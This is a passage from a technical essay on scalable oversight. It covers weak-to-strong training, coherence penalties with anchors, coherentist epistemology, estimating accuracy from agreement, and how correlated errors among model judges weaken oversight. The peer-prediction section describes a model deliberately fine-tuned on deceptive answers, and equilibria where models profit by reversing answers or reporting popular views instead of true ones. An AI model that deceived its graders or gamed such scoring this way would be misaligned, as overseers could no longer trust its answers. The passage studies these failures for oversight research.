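The bound treats each anchor as certain, but a training penalty can treat it as a noisy hint. Burns and a group at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model standing in for fallible human graders. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They then trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, as a ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered,

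$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 84% has recovered 80% of the gap.

Burns's group added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradict the supervisor. Write $p$ for the student's credence, $y$ for the weak label and $h$ for the student's own answer, which is 1 if $p$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The loss is

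$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{CE}(p, y) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(p, h),$$

where $\mathrm{CE}(p,y) = -y\ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p)$ is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for yes-or-no answers. With a threshold of 0.5, the second term is minus the logarithm of the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. It is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so it is another sharpening penalty. The whole loss combines sharpening with noisy anchors, without a coherence term.

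We can work out when the student overrules its supervisor. The slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds of $p$ is

$$p - \big[(1-\gamma)y + \gamma h\big],$$

so training moves $p$ towards the number in brackets. Suppose the student leans towards yes and the weak label is a definite no, so that $h = 1$ and $y = 0$. The target is then $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.75, the student settles at a credence of 0.75 and keeps its answer. If $\gamma$ is 0.3, its credence falls below 0.5, its own answer flips to no, and both terms now pull it to 0. Taking one question at a time, the student overrules a definite label only if $\gamma$ is more than a half. In a real model, labels on other questions also change the answer, so a smaller weight can still have an effect.

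The timing of the confidence term also matters. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), its weight $\gamma$ grows steadily from 0 to a maximum during training, so the student first learns the task from the weak labels and later relies more on its own answers. If the student has already copied the supervisor's errors by then, the confidence term will reinforce them.

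With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student did nearly as well as if it had trained on correct labels, and it copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. In some settings the term helped little or made performance worse.

A newer paper, *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), reports only a slight improvement from the confidence term in GPT-2 models on a dataset about harmlessness. The experiment used a weight of 0.2 because the term causes instability in small batches. By the calculation above, a student with this weight can overrule only uncertain labels, since the target $0.8y + 0.2$ exceeds a half only when $y$ is more than 0.375. The result is therefore little evidence about the effect of larger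 weights.

Another loss, reverse cross-entropy, did consistently better than standard cross-entropy in the same experiments. It swaps the roles of student and supervisor, giving $-p\ln y - (1-p)\ln(1-y)$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is $-\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$, which doesn't depend on $p$. The loss therefore pushes the student all the way to 0 or 1, whichever the supervisor favours, strongly if the supervisor is confident and not at all if the supervisor is at 0.5. This also sharpens the student's credences, but towards the supervisor's leanings instead of the student's own.

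*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) again measures success by the gap recovered, which is limited as evidence about human graders. A small model's errors may seem arbitrary to the large model, and so be hard to imitate. A model that has read a great deal of human writing can predict human errors much more easily. A student with human supervisors could therefore become a human simulator in cases where it would have overruled a small model. These experiments also gave the student a label for every training example, so they show how to use many unreliable anchors but not how to manage with a few.

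### Training against a betting adversary

Dragonevskiy (September 2026) put a coherence penalty and anchors together in one series of experiments. The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the 1.5-billion-parameter model whose credences appeared earlier. The adversary is a bettor who looks for contradictions, and the model's loss includes the profit the bettor can guarantee. Two kinds of bet count:

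- If the credences in a claim and its negation don't add up to 1, the bettor earns half the difference per unit staked. Credences of 0.8 and 0.5 give a profit of 0.15.
- If the model gives the same claim different credences in two question formats, the bettor buys in one and sells in the other, and again earns half the difference.

All runs also trained on the correct answers to real-world facts, so none was label-free. The first experiment compared this labelled training alone with the same training plus the adversary, with four runs of each. The second added a Brier penalty as an anchor. The table gives the results on held-out material, and its "labels only" column covers the control runs of both experiments.

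| Measure | Untrained | Labels only | Labels and adversary, 4 runs | Labels, adversary and anchor, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit from a claim and its negation | 0.237 | 0.282–0.331 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit across formats | 0.10 | 0.09–0.12 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55% | 83–86% | 79% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chained comparisons | 72–73% | 94–95% | 70% | 91% |

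Labelled training made the model much more accurate but, if anything, less coherent about negation. The adversary almost eliminated contradictions about negation, but without an anchor it also made the model less accurate.

The four runs gave very different results, which their averages don't show. One run matched the labelled controls, with 85.5% on facts and 97.5% on chained comparisons, and had a profit of only 0.006 from negation. Two others, the collapsed runs mentioned earlier, fell to chance on the chained comparisons. Their two patterns were 0.5 for everything, which corresponds to the middle of the coherent set, and confident answers unconnected to the truth, which correspond to the area near a wrong corner.

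The experiment failed two of the criteria that Dragonevskiy had set before the runs. Accuracy on facts fell by 7.3 points, which was too much. The profit across formats fell by more than the required factor of two, but the results with and without the adversary overlapped, so four runs were too few to count this as a success.

### What the anchor added

The anchor is a penalty of $0.5\,(p-t)^2$ on the credence $p$ in each proposition that the adversary bets on and whose truth $t$ is known. The negation of a true claim is anchored at 0, and a paraphrase has the same anchor as the original. Claims about fictional things have no anchor, because 0.5 is an honest answer to them. The penalty is 0.125 at a credence of 0.5 and 0.5 for a confident wrong answer, so it discourages both patterns of collapse. The labelled training in the first experiment also discouraged wrong answers, but it didn't label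 the adversary's own bets, which may explain why it failed to prevent the collapse.

In the second experiment, eight of the ten runs were stable, exactly the number Dragonevskiy had required. Of the other two, one had lost real accuracy and one scored 84.0% on chained comparisons, just below the 85% threshold. The experiment met all its criteria. In all ten runs, coherence also improved on chains of comparisons like those between the ten mountains, though the adversary never bet on these chains.

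Besides adding the anchor, Dragonevskiy made two other changes from the first experiment. He reduced the adversary's weight from 1 to 0.3, and he kept the best version of each model, judged by checks every 200 steps on held-out questions that included facts with known answers. Four extra runs with the anchor and the original weight reached 95.1% on chained comparisons, so the smaller weight wasn't essential. Keeping the best version could account for some of the improvement, because it uses labels to discard a collapsing model.

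A later experiment removed the adversary and kept the anchor, to find out which of them had done the work. The answer depends on the kind of contradiction:

- **Negation.** The anchor alone reduced the median profit from 0.282 to 0.118. This is unsurprising, because a model that learns the correct answer to a claim and the opposite answer to its negation has learned to make them add up to 1. Adding the adversary reduced the profit to 0.0015.
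- **Different formats.** The anchor alone did nothing. The average profit was 0.137, against 0.116 for labelled training without it. With the adversary as well, it fell to 0.041.

Correct labels didn't make the model answer consistently across formats, but the adversary did. This supports the idea that anchors can supply the facts while a coherence penalty extends them to other wordings. It doesn't show whether a few anchors are enough, because every proposition in the adversary's bets that had a known answer also had an anchor.

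### Larger models and near-certain answers

The method was less stable with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The profit from negation fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of four runs collapsed to 51.3% on facts and another narrowly missed the stability criterion. The profit across formats fell by a factor of 1.9, just short of the required two. In a follow-up, Dragonevskiy did two runs with a weaker adversary and two with a stronger anchor. None collapsed, and all scored 76–80% on facts. Two runs per setting are too few to say how reliable this is.

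The results also carried over to Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a different family. In six runs, accuracy on facts rose from 77.6% to 82.2% and the average profit across formats halved. Five of the six runs were stable. The trained model remained much more coherent than its control when Dragonevskiy phrased the negation in a way not used in training, though less so than with the familiar wording.

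In another variant, a small neural network learned to find the bets itself. It saw four real contradictions mixed with four decoys, without being told which were which, and came to put about 75% of its stakes on the real ones. The model trained against this network became about as coherent as the one trained against the exact adversary, but its accuracy on chained comparisons averaged only 73.5%. Finding contradictions without a list matters for ordinary text, where nobody has marked which statements are logically related.

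The most awkward case is the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, whose credences were nearly all close to 0 or 1. Dragonevskiy measured how informative its credences were by $1 - H(p)/H(0.5)$, where $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. The measure is 0 at a credence of 0.5, about 0.53 at 0.9, and 1 at a credence of 0 or 1. The 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 1 almost everywhere, and the cutoff for its least certain tenth of answers was 0.70 to 0.94, depending on the type of question. The 1.5-billion-parameter model mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

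Sharpening can do little to a model that is already nearly certain. SmolLM3-3B, from another developer, was much more confident about real things than about fictional ones, as we would hope. The near-certainty may therefore come from how Qwen's developers trained their models rather than from the models' size.

Dragonevskiy wrote this work alone, and no outside expert has reviewed it. The "referees" who prompted the experiment without the adversary were language models acting as reviewers. Dragonevskiy recorded the criteria set in advance in personal dated files, not in an outside registry. All the trained models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The test questions came from the same templates as the training questions, apart from the new wording for negation.

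The experiments also varied the strength of the anchors but not their number, and none included training without labels against the adversary. So we can't tell from them whether 94 anchors, or any other small number, would have kept the model away from the wrong corners.

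## Independent sources that are right more often than chance

We can use an anchor only if someone can check the proposition. When nobody can, we may still have several fallible sources that report on it, such as witnesses to a crime or different language models answering the same question. Agreement between them can be strong evidence, but only under conditions that philosophers and statisticians worked out long before language models existed.

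### A consistent story about a bishop

According to a coherence theory of truth, a proposition is true if it fits into a suitable system of propositions. Bertrand Russell objected that false propositions can fit into such systems too. His best-known example was "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder", about a Victorian historian who was not hanged. In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell (1959) recalls concluding that Harold Joachim's version of the theory gave no way to tell right judgements from wrong ones. He made a similar point in *What Is Truth?*, where he noted that a novelist could invent a past for the world that fits everything we know but never happened. Likewise, a training objective that rewards coherence and confidence gives consistent worlds the same score whether or not they are true.

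Defenders of the theory reply that truth is coherence with what people believe, and nobody believes the story in which the bishop hangs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, this reply is enough to answer Russell's version of the objection. The reply doesn't help anyone training a language model, because people do believe popular misconceptions. Russell may also have partly invented the theory he attacked. Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, say they believe that none of the philosophers usually called coherence theorists held the theory as people now understand it, though their paper argues for a more modest conclusion.

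A more modest theory holds that truth depends on the world and that coherence only justifies our beliefs. Laurence BonJour defended a version of it in 1985. The "alternative systems" objection to this theory is that for any coherent system of beliefs there could be another, equally coherent, that contradicts it, and coherence would justify both. According to Olsson's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025), most influential coherence theorists try to avoid this by giving a special role to some beliefs that are close to experience. These theorists then have to say whether those beliefs need any credibility of their own.

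### Witnesses who tell the same story

In 1946, C. I. Lewis gave the example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may be weak evidence. But a witness could tell many different false stories, so several witnesses would be very unlikely to tell the same one by chance.

Write $E_i$ for witness $i$'s report that $A$ is true. The witnesses are conditionally independent if, once we know whether $A$ is true, one report tells us nothing more about the others. Bayes' theorem then gives

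$$\frac{P(A \mid E_1, \dots, E_n)}{P(\neg A \mid E_1, \dots, E_n)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \times \prod_{i=1}^n \frac{P(E_i \mid A)}{P(E_i \mid \neg A)}.$$

Suppose the probability of $A$ starts at 0.5 and ten independent witnesses, each right 60% of the time, all report that $A$ is true. Each report multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Ten of them multiply the odds by about 57.7, which raises the probability to 0.98. If the witnesses are right only half the time, the probability stays at 0.5 however many of them agree. If they are right 40% of the time, ten agreeing reports lower it to 0.02.

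BonJour thought the witnesses needed no initial credibility as long as they were independent. Olsson proved in 2002 that this is wrong under the standard definitions. If a report on its own leaves the probability of $A$ unchanged, then $P(E_i \mid A) = P(E_i \mid \neg A)$, and its factor in the product is 1. The product of any number of such factors is also 1.

Michael Huemer has since proposed a weaker sense in which a witness lacks credibility, where one witness's report leaves the probability of $A$ unchanged if the other witness does not make the same report. Agreement between the two witnesses can then raise the probability. But a report that raises the probability when the other witness agrees, and leaves it unchanged otherwise, also raises it when we haven't yet heard from the other witness. Huemer's witnesses therefore have some credibility individually.

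How often a witness would be right by chance depends on how many answers are possible. Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, and a witness who is wrong picks any of the 99 innocent ones at random. A report from a witness who is right only 10% of the time still raises the named suspect's probability of guilt from 1% to 10%. Two matching reports from independent witnesses like this raise it to 55%, and three raise it to 93%. A witness who is right 1% of the time does no better than chance, so their report adds no information.

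### Why mutual support can't rank stories by truth

Lewis's witnesses all report the same thing. More often, witnesses report different things that fit together, for example that John was at the scene, that he owned the right type of gun and that he deposited a large sum the next day. Philosophers also call this fit coherence, meaning a degree of mutual support, which takes more than obeying the laws of probability. Tomoji Shogenji's measure, for instance, is the probability that all the claims are true divided by the product of their separate probabilities. It is 1 for unrelated claims.

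Reports that support each other more strongly are not always more likely to all be true, other things being equal, even when the witnesses are independent and individually credible. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that this holds for any measure of support based only on the prior probabilities of the claims. Their proof gives two sets of three claims and shows that which set is more likely to be true, given the reports, depends on how reliable the witnesses are.

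We can build such a pair. Three witnesses each place a different member of a three-person gang at the scene. The table compares two gangs with different habits.

| | Gang 1 | Gang 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probabilities | All three present 10%, exactly two 20%, none 70% | All three present 10%, exactly one 90% |
| Probability that all three reports are true, if witnesses are right 60% of the time | 0.23 | 0.20 |
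| The same, if witnesses are right 90% of the time | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Any measure based on the first row ranks the two gangs the same way however reliable the witnesses are, so it gets the order wrong for one kind of witness. Olsson proved a similar theorem in 2005 for two witnesses who make the same report and whose reliability is uncertain.

These theorems don't contradict the calculation with ten witnesses, where the prior and the reliability are known and every additional independent witness who is right more than half the time raises the probability. The theorems also allow greater mutual support to go with higher probability in most cases. Staffan Angere found this pattern in computer simulations for almost all the measures with independent standing in the literature.

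The theorems show that no score based only on how well answers support each other can rank sets of answers by truth in every case. This includes mutual predictability, the score that Internal Coherence Maximization uses, which measures how well a model's labels support each other.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The witness calculation required us to know how reliable the witnesses were. In 1979 Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate reliability without an answer key, while trying to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. Their key assumption, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, is that the sources' answers are independent once we know the true answer.

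Suppose three sources answer many yes-or-no questions, and source $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ whether the true answer is yes or no. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability

$$a_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

If we write $u_i = 2p_i - 1$, which is 0 for a source that guesses and 1 for one that is always right, this becomes

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = u_i u_j.$$

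Now suppose sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then

$$u_1u_2 = 0.48, \qquad u_1u_3 = 0.32, \qquad u_2u_3 = 0.24.$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives $u_1^2 = 0.64$, so $u_1$ is 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, then $u_2 = 0.6$ and $u_3 = 0.4$, and the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If it is −0.8, all the signs flip and the accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Two sources wouldn't be enough, because their agreement rate gives only one equation for two unknowns.

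Asking more questions can't help us choose between the two solutions, because if we reverse every true answer and replace each accuracy $p_i$ with $1-p_i$, every pattern of answers from the three sources has the same probability as before. The sign of a truth probe is ambiguous in the same way.

Assuming that the sources are better than chance rules out the mirror solution. We need to assume this for only one source, because the agreement rates then determine which of the others are also better than chance. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for labelling training data with many rough rules, assumes that the rules' average accuracy exceeds one half.

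If the sources' errors aren't independent, the method can estimate their accuracies wrongly even when every source is right more often than chance. Suppose the three sources follow a textbook that is right 75% of the time, and they match it on 90%, 80% and 70% of the questions. Their departures from the textbook are independent of each other and of the textbook's errors. They agree with each other exactly as often as before, so the calculation again gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which is how often they match the textbook. Their real accuracies are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, all better than chance.

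*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) notes that a model with such hidden common influences is in general not identifiable, meaning that different settings of the model can produce the same data. For language models, such an influence could be the text they all learned from.

### Paying for informative agreement

Dawid and Skene took the sources' answers as given. Peer prediction instead tries to motivate sources to answer honestly when nobody can check them. It pays participants for answers that help to predict other participants' answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely participant $t$'s answer is before and after seeing participant $s$'s answer, and participant $s$ receives

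$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t).$$

The expert doesn't have to know the correct answer. Qiu and colleagues show that honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant expects to gain by changing its answers while the others keep theirs, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. The theorem assumes that the participants and experts share the same prior beliefs. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for large groups drawn from one population.

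No other equilibrium has a higher expected score, but some have the same one. Suppose two participants are each right on 80% of questions, independently, and half the correct answers are yes. Their honest answers match 68% of the time, so the expert assigns a match a probability of 0.68. The score is $\ln(0.68/0.5) \approx 0.31$ for a match and $\ln(0.32/0.5) \approx -0.45$ for a mismatch.

| What the participants do | Share of matching answers | Average payment |
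|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 68% | 0.066 |
| One answers at random | 50% | −0.069 |
| One reverses every answer | 32% | −0.205 |
| Both reverse every answer | 68% | 0.066 |

If both participants swap yes and no in their answers, either one would lose by being the only one to return to honesty. In general, when the expert's probabilities are right, the average payment is the mutual information between the two answers, and consistently renaming the answers doesn't change it.

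Reporting a shared opinion can earn a higher reward than honesty. Suppose both participants know the popular answer to each question, which is yes for half the questions. If they always give it, their answers always match, and an expert who expects this gives a reward of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ every time, ten times the reward for honesty. The theorem of Qiu and colleagues still holds, because it assumes each participant has a single personal answer to report honestly or transform. A language model can represent both what it takes to be true and what most people would say, so it can also report the popular answer, an option the theorem leaves out.

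In practice the expert is a language model that has already learned what words mean, which makes the reversed equilibrium harder to reach. Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs of answers and an expert with only 135 million parameters. This second step recovered most of the lost accuracy, and it worked better than training on a 7-billion-parameter model's direct judgments of the answers.

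The method's results also depend on the group and the expert. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored below honest ones when they were a minority, but above them when they made up half the group or more. A smaller expert usually still scored honest participants higher in groups that were at least half deceptive. The scores' correlation with accuracy was 0.80 across topics in mathematics, but −0.56 in general knowledge. We expect the method to do worst where models share popular mistakes, though Qiu and colleagues suggest that disagreement in prior beliefs explains its weaker results outside science and mathematics.

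### How often different models make the same mistake

Dawid and Skene's method and the witness calculation both assume independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption on existing results from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure.

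More recent studies express the problem as a number of effective votes. If $n$ sources have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand sources count as fewer than 2.5.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on a panel of 21 judge configurations that check labels for online shopping. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. One group had five small open-weight models with two prompts each, and another had three frontier models from different companies.

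| Study and panel | Sources | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, judge configurations | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The frontier models were each 91–93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Using models from different companies didn't help much. On the same 400 pairs of responses, the average correlation between frontier models from different companies was 0.42, against 0.40 between Google's own models. The correlation between frontier and open-weight models was only 0.07. Adding the five open-weight models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of votes, but independent voters help less if they are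 often wrong, and the larger panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models alone.

Kohli's nine model judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on 99.99%. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 human annotators, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable alternative readings. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, even with access to the correct answers.

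Models that miss the same question often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found hints of the same pattern on difficult science questions, where GPT-4.1 and Claude models were confident in some of the same wrong answers. There were only 12 shared errors, however, and according to the paper, faulty questions could explain some of them.

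Combining models can still help. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than any of its members, even with only 2.6 effective votes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models can select correct answers better than models trained to grade each step of the reasoning. Wrong answers to open questions tend to scatter across many options, as in Lewis's example of false witnesses, so the most common answer is often right. The advantage shrinks as the models' errors become more correlated, and blind spots that all the models share limit accuracy.

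Agreement between sources can still give bounds on their accuracy when their errors aren't independent. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) takes this approach because language models share training text, benchmarks and alignment methods, so their errors may depend on each other in any way. Suppose three models each err on at most 8% of yes-or-no questions, and all agree on 85% of them. They can't all be wrong together on more than 8% of the questions, so at least 77 of every 85 agreed answers, or about 91%, are right. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together on only about 0.05% of the questions.

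The 8% figure has to come from checked answers. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share.
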